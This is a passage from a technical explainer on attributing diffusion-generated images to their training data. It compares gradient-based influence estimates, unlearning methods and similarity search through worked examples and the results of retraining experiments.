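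The theory behind TRAK doesn't justify this change. Zheng and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two quantities, and the mixture that corresponded to the true loss did worst. They suggested that the substitute preserves more information about how the prediction responds to the weights, but said they couldn't explain the result satisfactorily.

In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) say they think D-TRAK's substitute for the loss works because it takes the true noise out of the comparison. The loss compares each model's prediction with the true noise, so a change in loss compares the two models only indirectly. Suppose the true noise is (1, 1), the original model predicts (1, 0) and the counterfactual model predicts (0, 1). Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss change is zero even though the predictions are quite different. D-TRAK's substitute also misses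 this difference, because it reduces each prediction to its size and these two are the same size.

Their own method estimates the squared distance between the predictions, which is 2 in this example. It had a higher LDS than both TRAK and D-TRAK in their experiments, which supports the explanation. Because the distance can't be negative, it shows how far an image moved the model's prediction but not whether the image made the output more or less likely.

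*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines influence as a local change in the diffusion score, the model's prediction of how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. It estimates this change from the similarity between gradients.

D-TRAK was a large improvement, but its estimates are still rough, since an LDS of 16% is a weak correlation. It scored higher on real photographs that the model hadn't trained on (21% for the full CIFAR-10 model) than on the generated images that people usually want to trace.

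### Unlearning the generated image

Wang and colleagues' 2024 method changes the model instead of comparing gradients. Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not trained on a given image. One could unlearn each training image in turn and check whether the model got worse at reconstructing the output, but that would take a separate adjustment for every training image. They reversed the procedure, so that it takes only one:

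1. Start with the trained model and treat the generated image as if it had been in the training set.
2. Adjust the weights to increase the loss on that image, while limiting the damage to everything else the model has learned.
3. Measure the loss on every training image before and after the adjustment.
4. Rank the training images by how much their loss rose.

If making the model unlearn a generated picture of a red bus also increases its loss on a certain training photograph of a bus, that photograph probably contributed to the picture.

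The limit on damage in step 2 is essential. Wang and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the model's performance on the training set is to each weight. They kept only its diagonal to save computation. The adjustment is:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(output)

The number α sets the step size, and a single step was sometimes enough. F⁻¹ makes weights that matter a lot for the training set move less. When Wang and colleagues left out F⁻¹, removing the method's 500 highest-ranked images raised the loss on the output no more than removing 500 random ones. They got the best results by adjusting only certain weights in the layers that connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture.

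For a small step, the loss on a training image z rises by about:

(α/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(output)

Apart from α, this is the influence function with F in place of H. The reversal works because the order of the two gradients doesn't affect the product. It has the advantage of measuring the actual loss on each training image after the adjustment, whereas the influence function would estimate that loss from a gradient.

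Measuring all those losses is slow. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, improved the rankings by replacing the diagonal of F with the EK-FAC approximation, but ranking 100,000 training images for one output still took two hours. At that rate, ranking Stable Diffusion's 2.3 billion training images would take more than five years.

Reversing the procedure also weakens the causal claim. Serrà and colleagues note that the output's effect on a training image correlates with the training image's effect on the output, but doesn't establish it. Under the equation above, the two effects are the same only for small steps, and only to the extent that F resembles H.

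Serrà and colleagues' version of the method, from Sony AI, continues training on ordinary training images while it unlearns the output, so it doesn't need F. It stops when the model reconstructs the output almost as badly as an untrained network would, which prevents the model from forgetting too much or too little. It also measures the change in loss relative to the size of the loss, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

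The most important change Serrà and colleagues made, and the simplest, was to use the same noise when measuring an image's loss before and after unlearning. The loss depends heavily on the particular noise that the program adds to the image. Earlier methods used different noise each time, so some of the apparent change in loss was due to the noise. When Serrà and colleagues went back to using different noise, performance on captioned photographs fell by 19%.

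In retraining tests by Serrà and colleagues on three datasets, the new version beat both D-TRAK and the method from Lin and colleagues on average, while the 2024 unlearning method did little better than choosing images at random. In its inventors' tests, the 2024 method had matched or beaten D-TRAK on most measures. The two groups used different models, and Serrà and colleagues adjusted the 2024 method's settings on only one of their datasets, so they may have underrated it. But a method whose results depend so much on its settings is hard to trust with a new generator, where nobody knows the correct attributions in advance.

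### Errors in the ranking and effects of groups

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step of TRAK introduces. Treating the model as linear can produce an error as large as the influence itself. Compressing the gradients adds more error, so TRAK's ranking of the training examples can differ a lot from the true one. TRAK can still separate examples with a large influence from those with hardly any, as long as the compression isn't too severe.

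A simulation with a 200-parameter model tested how well TRAK estimates influence. It compared a weak case of high influence, where the test example was identical to the training example, with a strong case of low influence, where the two were unrelated. The true influence was 1.66 times as large in the first case. TRAK's estimate was 1.42 times as large when it compressed the gradients to 150 numbers, but only 0.42 times as large with 20, so influence looked greater in the unrelated case. The paper's main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt any scheme that would use such scores to pay contributors in exact proportions, which is much harder than picking out a few strong influences.

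A single score per image also doesn't show what the image contributed. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* gives the example of a generated watercolour of a dog. One training image may have contributed mainly to the dog and another to the watercolour style, but both could receive the same score. The paper's method follows changes inside the network at successive stages of denoising, so it can trace the dog and the style separately. It can also calculate the effect of removing a training image from its stored descriptions of the training set, but this differs from retraining the generator without the image.

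All these methods score images individually, so they can miss effects that appear only when several images are removed together. The influence function estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. If the model can learn the same detail from any of ten copies of a photograph, each copy may have an influence of zero, and the sum would wrongly predict that removing all ten changes nothing.

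The LDS would rarely reveal this mistake. A random half of the training set leaves out all ten copies only about once in a thousand draws, and the test uses only 100 draws. The LDS also assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its images' scores. Wang and colleagues say this is not true of their unlearning method or of similarity search, so they retrained models without the chosen images, despite the computation required.

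## How images unlike the output shape it

Attribution methods score every training image, including those that look nothing like the output, and some of the scores are negative. A photograph of a parked car could affect a generated picture of a dog in several ways. It might have pushed the generator away from that picture during training. It might have been a wrong answer while a separate network was learning what the word "dog" means. Or it might have helped form a general prediction that the program subtracts when generating any image. People could call the car a "negative example" in each case, but only pushing the generator away from the output counts as negative influence.

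### Training images that push the output away

In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) looked for positive and negative influence at each step of denoising. They trained small generators on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. At each step, they took the generator's best guess at the finished picture and used TRAK to estimate how each training image affected the generator's ability to reconstruct that guess.

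The images with the most positive influence tended to resemble the output throughout. Early on, the most negative images differed from it in an obvious way, such as subject, background or colour. Towards the end, the most negative images increasingly looked like the output too.

Georgiev and colleagues examined when a generated picture became a horse. Denoising counted down from step 1,000 to step 0, and they restarted it from half-finished versions of the picture to see what each could still become. The chance of getting a horse rose sharply between about step 650 and step 500. Horses began to appear among the most positive training images around step 575, but among the most negative ones only after about step 500, when a horse was nearly certain. By then, no training image could turn the picture into something else, but it could still pull undecided details, such as the horse's colour,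 away from how they ended up. A training image of a brown horse may then work against a white horse in the output, while one of a lorry no longer makes any difference.

The same training image can help at one stage of generation and harm at another. For a generated red car on a grey background, the most helpful training image in the early steps was a red car on grass. Later, that image became the most harmful in the training set. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that it first helped to form the shape of the car, and that its grass then pulled the background away from grey.

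A similarity search would probably rank the red car on grass highly and present it as a source of the output, which would be right only for the early steps. A single influence score for the whole process could also mislead, because the image's early and later effects could cancel out and make an important image look irrelevant. Georgiev and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores for the same output at steps 500 or more apart.

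These signs are estimates. The researchers retrained models without the images that had the highest positive scores, so they didn't directly confirm that removing the red car on grass would have improved the later steps.

### How a similar image can have negative influence

The influence function allows the same thing to happen in a single calculation. In the earlier example, H had entries only on its diagonal, which meant that the two features were unrelated in the training set. Suppose instead that they usually occur together:

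H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The output has features (1, 0.2) and a training image has features (0.3, 1). As before, the labels match and the error terms equal 1. The dot product is positive:

1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

To find the influence, we first multiply the training image's features by the inverse of H:

H⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

H⁻¹ (0.3, 1) ≈ (−1.39, 2.11)

influence ≈ 1 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × 2.11 ≈ −0.97

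Suppose the first feature is sand and the second is sea. The output is mostly sand with a little sea, and the training image is mostly sea with a little sand. Both contain sand and sea, so their dot product is positive. But in this training set, a picture with that much sea would usually have a sand value of about 0.8, and this one has only 0.3. To fit it, the model relies more on the weight for sea and less on the weight for sand. The output depends mainly on the weight for sand, so the training image makes the model worse at producing that output.

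The training image would need a sand value above about 0.71 to help. That threshold depends on how often sand and sea occur together in all the other images, so a similarity search can't find it.

### Mismatched captions in the text encoder

A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the generator. Stable Diffusion v1 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP that OpenAI released. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the model, describes this encoder as fixed and pretrained, so training Stable Diffusion didn't change it. Whatever the encoder captures about teapots came from the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP.

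CLIP's training images were collected separately from Stable Diffusion's training set. They were also collected earlier, because LAION used the finished CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep in that set. Both collections came from the web, so they probably share some images.

During CLIP's training, the other images in the batch served as wrong answers for each caption. For "a glass teapot", they might have included a tower, a dog and a china teapot. Training pushed the caption's vector away from each of them, so they all affected where it ended up. The push is strongest for the wrong answers whose vectors are most similar to the caption's, so the china teapot would have had more effect than the tower.

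CLIP's training compares one summary vector per caption with matching and mismatched images, while Stable Diffusion uses a sequence of vectors for the separate pieces of the prompt. The same encoder weights produce both, so the mismatched images still affect the vectors that Stable Diffusion receives, but less directly.

A photograph of a tower that Stable Diffusion never trained on could have slightly changed how it draws a teapot, if the photograph was used to train CLIP, its text encoder. A search of Stable Diffusion's training set can't return that photograph, and removing images from the set and retraining the generator won't reveal the photograph's effect unless someone retrains CLIP as well. Georgiev and colleagues' captioned generators, for example, reused the text encoder and image compressor from Stable Diffusion 2, so their tests couldn't measure the effect of those parts' earlier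 training.

A full counterfactual would be awkward even with unlimited computing power, because removing a photograph from CLIP's training set would produce a slightly different CLIP. With that CLIP, LAION might have kept a slightly different set of images for the generator.

### The prediction that guidance subtracts

At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion usually makes two predictions of the noise, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. It combines them using a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*:

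guided prediction = w × (prediction with prompt) − (w − 1) × (prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale, w, controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. The example code on CompVis' model card sets w to 7.5, so the program takes 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction without it. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines w this way; Ho and Salimans' w is one smaller.

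Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the prediction is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it. The guided prediction is 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95. This is the same as starting from 0.20 and adding 7.5 times the 0.10 difference that the prompt makes.

Now suppose that a different training set would have changed one or both predictions by 0.01.

| What changes | With prompt | Without prompt | Guided prediction | Change |
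|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Only the prediction without the prompt | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.885 | −0.065 |
| Only the prediction with the prompt | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.025 | +0.075 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.960 | +0.010 |

Training data that affects only the prediction without the prompt has its effect reversed and multiplied by 6.5. If it affects both predictions equally, most of this amplified effect cancels out. One network makes both predictions, so most training images probably affect both to some extent, and it's hard to say in advance how much of a given image's effect will remain.

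The network learns to work without a prompt because the training program sometimes replaces the caption with a blank. A blank favours no particular subject, so the network's prediction without a prompt reflects the full range of pictures in the training set. For Stable Diffusion v1, though, only the later v1-3 and v1-4 stages dropped captions, 10% of the time, according to the model card. Those stages used subsets of images that a scoring program had rated as attractive. The v1-4 stage ran for 225,000 steps in batches of 2,048, so the network saw roughly 46 million examples without captions during that stage. But it had already learned from the wider collection and kept those weights as its starting point.

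The subtraction removes whatever the picture would have contained anyway. Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, analysed a simplified generator and separated guidance into three effects. Guidance moves the picture towards the average for the prompt's category, strengthens features distinctive of that category, and weakens features common across the whole dataset. They found that real generators behave similarly until the noise becomes low.

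Guidance can change generated images a great deal. Ho and Salimans tested generators that draw a requested class of object at 64 × 64 pixels. The Inception score, which is high when a classifier confidently recognises the images and they cover many classes, rose from 54 with no guidance to 260 at a scale of 5. The images also became less varied and, as a group, less like the real ones. FID, which measures the distance between the two groups, rose from 1.8 to 26. Strongly guided images tended to have saturated colours.

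When the program generates a glass teapot, training photographs of streets, dogs and car parks help to define the generic picture that it subtracts. This could easily improve the teapot, in which case the photographs have a positive influence even though they contribute through a subtracted term.

Many influence estimates would miss this route because they use the training loss, which measures one prediction at a time and doesn't include the guided combination. Retraining the generator and comparing the finished pictures would capture it, if both pictures were generated with the same guidance scale.

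### An average of the whole training set

Even without guidance or captions, the training objective gives every image some part in the prediction. There is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, give it as a weighted average of all the training images:

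D = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − xⱼ|²/2σ²)

Here x is the noisy picture, xᵢ is training image i, and σ is the strength of the noise. The term |x − xᵢ|² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. D is the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture, which gives the same information as a prediction of the noise.

The weights are another softmax, with the noise level acting as the temperature. Here wᵢ is the probability that the noisy picture began as training image i. With little noise, the nearest image gets nearly all the weight. As the noise increases, more images could plausibly have produced the same noisy picture, so the weights even out.

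A weight still isn't an influence. If we remove image i, the other weights have to grow so that they add up to 1 again, and the new average is (D − wᵢxᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ). Subtracting the old average gives the shift:

shift = wᵢ(D − xᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ)

The shift depends on the image's weight and on its distance from the average, D. Even an image with a large weight hardly matters if removing it would leave the average in the same place.

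Suppose each "image" is a single number, the training set is 0, 1 and 4, and the noisy input is 0.8. Then D is 0.59 when σ = 1 and 1.44 when σ = 4.

| Training point | Distance from input | Weight at σ = 1 | Shift if removed | Weight at σ = 4 | Shift if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 42% | 0.43 | 36% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 57% | 0.55 | 37% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 27% | 0.94 |

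The shifts are sizes, ignoring direction. At the lower noise level, a nearest-neighbour search would rank the points correctly, since the nearest matters most and the farthest hardly matters. At the higher level, the order is reversed. The point at 1 is still the nearest and still has the largest weight, but it matters least because it's close to the average of the other two. The point at 4 matters most because no other training point pulls the answer in that direction.

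Generation starts with the most noise, which is when distant images matter. Each later step starts from the picture the earlier steps produced.

### Why generators don't simply return training images

Real generators can't be following this formula exactly. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on one image. In the example, at σ = 0.2, the point at 1 has 99.9% of the weight, so the answer is almost exactly 1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop. As the picture gets closer to a training image, that image gains weight, which moves the picture closer still, until it becomes a copy. A perfectly trained generator could therefore only reproduce its training set, so any new picture has to come from the network's failure to learn the formula.

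Kamb and Ganguli explained this failure for convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. These networks can predict each pixel only from a small area around it, and they must apply the same rule everywhere in the picture.

A network that had to apply the same rule everywhere but could use the whole picture could at best produce training images shifted up, down or sideways. Limiting it to small areas makes a much bigger difference, because separate parts of the picture can then move towards different training images. With both limits, a patch can come from any part of any training image. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit with their neighbours, and there are far more possible mosaics than training images.

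They turned this into a formula and tested it against small trained networks, starting both from the same noise. The formula predicted the networks' individual outputs very well. For the network design it fitted best, it typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the pixel variation on four standard collections of small images. It also explains why generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. In the late steps, a network that draws each part using only a small area around it can add a convincing arm regardless of the arms elsewhere in the picture.

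The pieces of a generated beach could therefore come from training images that don't look like beaches. A patch of sand might match part of a desert or a building site. CLIP and DINO condense each picture into one vector, so a search that uses them could easily miss those images. The theory fits less well when the network has attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. It accounted for about 77% of the variation for such networks on CIFAR-10. Stable Diffusion also has attention layers, so its outputs are probably not simple mosaics.

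Some kinds of similarity may track influence better than others, however. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution method from Kamb and Ganguli's formula. The method compares small patches of the output with patches of every training image at several noise levels, then adds up the softmax weights. It doesn't use the generator at all, but in the paper's experiments it performed nearly as well as methods that use gradients. This result is a fair argument against dismissing similarity altogether. The method is quite different from comparing two embeddings, because it uses what the theory implies about how a generator learns. Like an embedding search, though, it can't distinguish between two generators trained on the same data.

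### The average and spread of the training set

Other work looks for simpler descriptions of what a generator takes from its training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) states the goal of finding a theory in which a few parameters represent all the complexity of the data.

The simplest version keeps only the mean and the covariance. The mean is the average training image, and the covariance records how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. For example, if the top of a photograph is bright blue, the pixels next to each other there probably all are. If the data followed a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many dimensions, these statistics would describe it completely. In one dimension, the best denoiser would be:

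D = μ + [λ/(λ + σ²)] × (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean and λ is the variance. When the noise is high, the fraction is small and the answer stays close to the mean. As the noise falls, the answer depends more on the input.

The training points 0, 1 and 4 have a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 2.89. For the input 0.8 at σ = 4, this formula gives 1.53, fairly close to the ideal denoiser's 1.44. At σ = 1 it gives 1.02, far from the ideal denoiser's 0.59. So the mean and variance summarize this training set reasonably well at high noise, but individual points matter at lower noise.

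Wang and Vastola found much the same in real neural networks. At moderate and high noise, the networks' predictions were close to those of the Gaussian formula, and the networks learned this Gaussian part first in training. The match was close enough that they could use the formula to skip the first 15% to 30% of the denoising steps and still get high-quality pictures on CIFAR-10. At low noise, a mixture of several Gaussians described the networks better than the exact training images did, which is consistent with the networks having learned something more general than their training images.

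While the Gaussian description holds, it hardly makes sense to ask which image the prediction came from. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) derives that a linear denoiser's results depend on its training set only through the mean and covariance, so two quite different training sets can produce the same denoiser. In the one-dimensional example, replacing 0, 1 and 4 with two points at −0.03 and 3.37 would leave the mean, the variance and every prediction the same. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) demonstrates this with two two-dimensional datasets that have the same mean and covariance, one with three clusters and the other with two. A linear denoiser generated the same distribution from each.

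Real images are not Gaussian, so this explanation can only be partial. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) points out that they have more complicated patterns, over longer distances, than a covariance can describe. It cites earlier work in which a covariance-based rule for how much of a picture the network should use failed on handwritten digits. The covariance might determine where a picture is light and dark, but it can't determine the appearance of an object such as a horse.

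### Photographs behind painted styles

If a generator learns general facts about images from all its training data, ordinary photographs should affect the paintings it produces. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested how well a generator trained almost entirely on photographs could imitate artists.

Researchers started from a collection of photographs and removed images whose captions mentioned art or whose CLIP embeddings were close to art-related terms, which left 9.1 million images. They checked 10,000 of these by hand and found no paintings. About 0.7% contained other art, mostly things like sculptures, logos and installations. By comparison, they estimated that about a third of the images in one of Stable Diffusion's training subsets contained artwork. They used BERT as the text encoder because it learned from text alone, whereas CLIP might have brought in knowledge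 of art from its own training images.

They then fine-tuned the generator separately for each of 17 artists, on 9 to 50 paintings each. 76% of human judges preferred the fine-tuned generator's imitations of an artist's style to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 given only the artist's name. The generator won 32% of the time against a stronger method that used Stable Diffusion to copy the style of a reference image.

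A couple of dozen paintings could teach the generator a palette and a style of brushwork, but it must have learned how to draw rivers, streets and people in new arrangements mostly from the photographs. There is some room for doubt, because about 65,000 of the 9.1 million images (0.7%) still contain some art, and photographers make artistic choices too.

Ren and colleagues also tried to identify the individual training images behind some of the outputs. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the fine-tuning set. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were photographs. Ren and colleagues used the 2023 method from Wang and colleagues, which ranks training images by the similarity of their embeddings, so the results show only that the photographs resembled the outputs, perhaps because they had similar scenes. They didn't remove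 these photographs and retrain the generator to test whether they had influenced the outputs. The generator's ability to paint at all after training on so little art is better evidence that photographs influenced its paintings.

### When every image contributes a little

One could reply that most of these influences are too small and too similar to be useful. If all 2.3 billion images contributed, saying so doesn't help anyone decide which photographer to credit.

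The ideal denoiser's formula supports this reply. When there is enough noise, all N training images have nearly the same weight, and removing image xᵢ shifts the denoiser's output D by about (D − xᵢ)/(N − 1). Suppose pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 255, and a pixel in one training image is 100 levels darker than average. With 2.3 billion training images, removing that one would brighten the pixel in the output by about 0.00000004 of a level.

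The ranking would be useless even if we could measure shifts that small. At this noise level, the formula for the shift no longer contains the noisy picture, so it ranks the training images in the same order for every output. The images farthest from the average image rank highest. A plain white square might outrank every photograph of a dog, whether the output was a dog or a teapot. To find out what was special about the training images behind one output, we would have to set this shared effect aside.

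Small effects can add up when many images shift the output in the same direction. If a tenth of the training set averaged 100 levels darker than the whole at that pixel, removing all of it would brighten the output there by about 11 levels, which is easy to see. So it can be reasonable to say that dark photographs as a group affected a picture, even if no single one did.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a related reason why individual images have less influence in larger training sets. It compares linear denoisers trained on separate halves of a collection of face images. Their outputs differed in overall layout at high noise and in fine details at low noise, but the differences shrank as the number of images grew. With enough data, the two denoisers would learn the same statistics despite sharing no training images.

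Even when researchers removed larger groups of training images, they found it hard to identify the most influential group. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They divided 28,000 photographs of celebrities' faces into 12 clusters and retrained the generator repeatedly, leaving out one cluster each time. They chose clusters because their earlier work had found that a generated face kept its identity until they removed a whole group of similar training images.

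Briq and colleagues measured how far each generated face moved in the generator's compressed representation, averaging over five training seeds. Removing a random cluster moved the face by 0.58 on average, and removing the most influential cluster moved it by 0.72, only about 23% more. Retraining itself may account for some of the movement in both cases, so the true relative difference between clusters could be larger. But retraining also makes the ranking unstable. Models trained with different seeds had the same most influential cluster only 25% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance.

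These clusters held more than 2,000 images each on average, and their order still depended heavily on the training seed, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank individual images. This instability doesn't justify crediting the closest-looking image instead. If an output depends a little on every training image, ranking by resemblance imposes a definite order on images whose effects may be almost equal.

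## Experiments that compare similarity with removal

Ranking training images by resemblance could still often identify the ones that influenced a generated image. To test this, researchers compare the effect of removing the images that a similarity search ranks highest with the effect of removing those that an influence estimator chooses.

### Removing up to 4,000 photographs from MS COCO

Wang and colleagues designed a large test of this kind in 2024 for their unlearning method. Their 2025 paper, which added an improved version of the method called AbU+, has the fullest results.

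For each of 110 generated images, the researchers removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 of MS COCO's 118,287 photographs that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and measured the rise in loss. As a baseline, they removed photographs at random. Training one model took about 16 hours on a data-centre GPU, and the 2024 experiments on MS COCO took about 77,000 GPU hours in total.

The table gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths. The last two columns show this rise minus the random baseline, as a share of AbU+'s effect.

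| How the images were chosen | 500 removed | 4,000 removed | Share of AbU+'s effect (500) | Share of AbU+'s effect (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Similar pixels | 3.59 | 3.98 | 3% | 7% |
| Similar captions (CLIP) | 3.82 | 5.52 | 13% | 28% |
| Similar images (DINOv2) | 3.89 | 6.26 | 16% | 39% |
| Similar images (CLIP) | 4.18 | 6.44 | 29% | 41% |
| Similar images (DINO) | 4.76 | 8.06 | 54% | 63% |
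| JourneyTRAK | 4.44 | 5.72 | 40% | 31% |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 7.05 | 72% | 50% |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 9.59 | 83% | 85% |
| AbU+ | 5.83 | 10.70 | 100% | 100% |

The rise in loss from removing random photographs has to be subtracted first because it has little to do with the missing photographs. Removing 4,000 random photographs raised the loss no more than removing 500. This is probably because the original model generated the image, so almost any newly trained model will reconstruct it less well.

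After that subtraction, the photographs that CLIP ranked highest clearly mattered. But removing CLIP's top 500 had 29% of the effect of removing AbU+'s top 500, and for 4,000 removals the share was 41%. DINO's shares were much higher, at 54% and 63%. The standard errors are about 0.15 for 500 removals and 0.35 or less for 4,000, so chance is very unlikely to explain these gaps. Nobody knows which 500 photographs mattered most, so a method better than AbU+ might make all these shares smaller.

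Similarity also caught up somewhat as the lists grew longer. One plausible reason is that it finds the right part of the training set, such as the photographs of buses, more easily than it finds the particular bus photographs that mattered most. A method doesn't need to be as precise when 4,000 images are removed.

DINO beat some methods designed to estimate influence. It did better than JourneyTRAK, the method of Georgiev and colleagues, at every list length, and better than TRAK at 4,000 removals. JourneyTRAK uses the output at a single noise level, which may put it at a disadvantage when the test measures loss across all noise levels. The 2024 paper also tested DataInf, which uses an approximation better suited to lightly fine-tuned models. Removing its top 4,000 photographs raised the loss by only 3.9, less than removing CLIP's top 500. A poor estimate of influence can therefore be less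 useful than a good measure of resemblance, even if it uses the generator's gradients.

Similarity search needs a good measure of similarity to find influential photographs. Although DINOv2 is the later version of DINO, removing its top 500 photographs had less than a third of the effect of removing DINO's. Neither paper explains why.

The main practical advantage of similarity search is its speed. With the embeddings already stored, a DINO search took 12 milliseconds, while AbU+ took more than two hours. D-TRAK took 47 seconds, about twice as long as generating the image, and needed more storage than the training photographs.

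The 2024 paper also reported how many random photographs would have to be removed to raise the loss as much as removing each method's top 500. For DINO, the number was about 44,300, or 37.5% of the training set. For the original unlearning method, it was 57,500. DINO achieved 77% of the unlearning method's effect by this measure, and 61% by the increase in loss over the baseline. These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure a fixed quantity of influence.

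Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the photographs had simply made the model worse at everything. For each of 40 generated images, they compared the original and retrained models' versions of the image itself, of images from similar captions, and of images from unrelated captions. After 4,000 removals, the CLIP similarity between the old and new versions was 0.61 for the image itself, 0.83 for the related images and 0.79 for the unrelated ones. In one example, the retrained model could no longer reproduce a particular picture of a bus but still drew other buses much as before.

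### Using CLIP to measure the change

The loss is only one way to measure what a removal did. The researchers also generated each image again from the same starting noise and compared it with the original, both by its pixels and by CLIP similarity. Each measure gives a different share of AbU+'s effect:

| Measure of change | CLIP search, 500 | CLIP search, 4,000 | DINO search, 500 | DINO search, 4,000 |
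|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17% | 33% | 27% | 52% |
| Training loss | 29% | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| CLIP similarity | 32% | 52% | 63% | 77% |

Both searches score best when the change is measured with CLIP. This is a problem for the CLIP search because the same kind of embedding is used to choose the photographs and to assess the result. If CLIP embeddings don't capture which way a bus is facing, the search won't favor photographs of buses facing that way, and the measured change may be very small even when the bus in the new picture faces the other way.

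DINO's share rises too, so CLIP's agreement with itself can't be the whole explanation. The photographs that a similarity search selects for removal tend to show the same subject, so removing them may mostly change the subject of the new picture, which CLIP detects well. On this measure, DINO did slightly better than D-TRAK at 4,000 removals, although D-TRAK's removals changed the pixels much more.

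In the pixel results with 500 removals, the CLIP search's advantage over random removal was only slightly larger than its standard error, so the 17% could easily be zero. Measuring loss favors AbU+, which chooses photographs by predicted changes in loss. When the researchers measured pixels instead, D-TRAK did slightly better than AbU+. But AbU+ and the two searches ranked in the same order on all three measures, with AbU+ ahead of both searches.

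### Comparing patches instead of whole images

CLIP and DINO are general-purpose encoders, and a similarity measure based on how generators learn might do better. Zhao and colleagues' patch method is such a measure, and it never uses the generator.

They tested it on two sets of 5,000 small images, one of cars and horses from CIFAR-10 (called CIFAR-2) and one of celebrities' faces (CelebA). The table gives the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well each method predicted the results of training on random halves of the data.

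| Method | CIFAR-2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Pixel similarity | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| TRAK | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Patch method | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| D-TRAK | 18.8% | 16.8% |

The patch method did much better than CLIP, which did worse than a plain comparison of pixels, and came close to D-TRAK, the best gradient method. But D-TRAK's lead is larger than the table shows, because the table uses a quick version that calculates gradients at only ten noise levels. With 100 levels, as in the results of Zheng and colleagues described earlier, D-TRAK scored 26% on CIFAR-2 and TRAK did as well as the patch method. On the full CIFAR-10 set, the patch method scored 7.4%, less than half of D-TRAK's score with 100 levels.

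Zhao and colleagues also ran a removal test, which doesn't assume that the effects of individual training images add up. For each of 60 generated images, they removed the 1,000 training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 6.7 for CLIP, 7.7 for D-TRAK and 8.4 for the patch method. On CelebA, the medians were 10.3, 13.2 and 14.4, in the same order.

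Measured in pixels, removing the patch method's images had a larger effect than removing D-TRAK's. That measure may favour the patch method, which chooses images by comparing pixels, just as a CLIP measure may favour a CLIP search. Measured by CLIP similarity, D-TRAK's removals had a slightly larger effect.

In one example, the original model drew a car. When retrained without CLIP's top 1,000 images, it still drew a car, as it did after random removals. When retrained without the images chosen by the patch method or D-TRAK, it drew something between a car and a horse.

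Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method formalises how people guess where a picture came from, which relies on "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality". They argue that some training images are more responsible for an output regardless of which model produced it. Their results support the weaker claim that generators trained on the same data are similar enough for a method to predict some of their behaviour without examining them. But this evidence came from retraining particular models, so the claim may not hold for a generator that learned in an unusual way.

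### Leaving out whole classes and styles

People often want to know the effect of a group of training images, such as one artist's work, rather than that of a single image. *GUDA* tested this by leaving whole groups out of the training data.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained one model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more models that each left out one class. They generated 2,048 images with the full model. For each image, they considered the most influential class to be the one whose removal most reduced the image's estimated likelihood.

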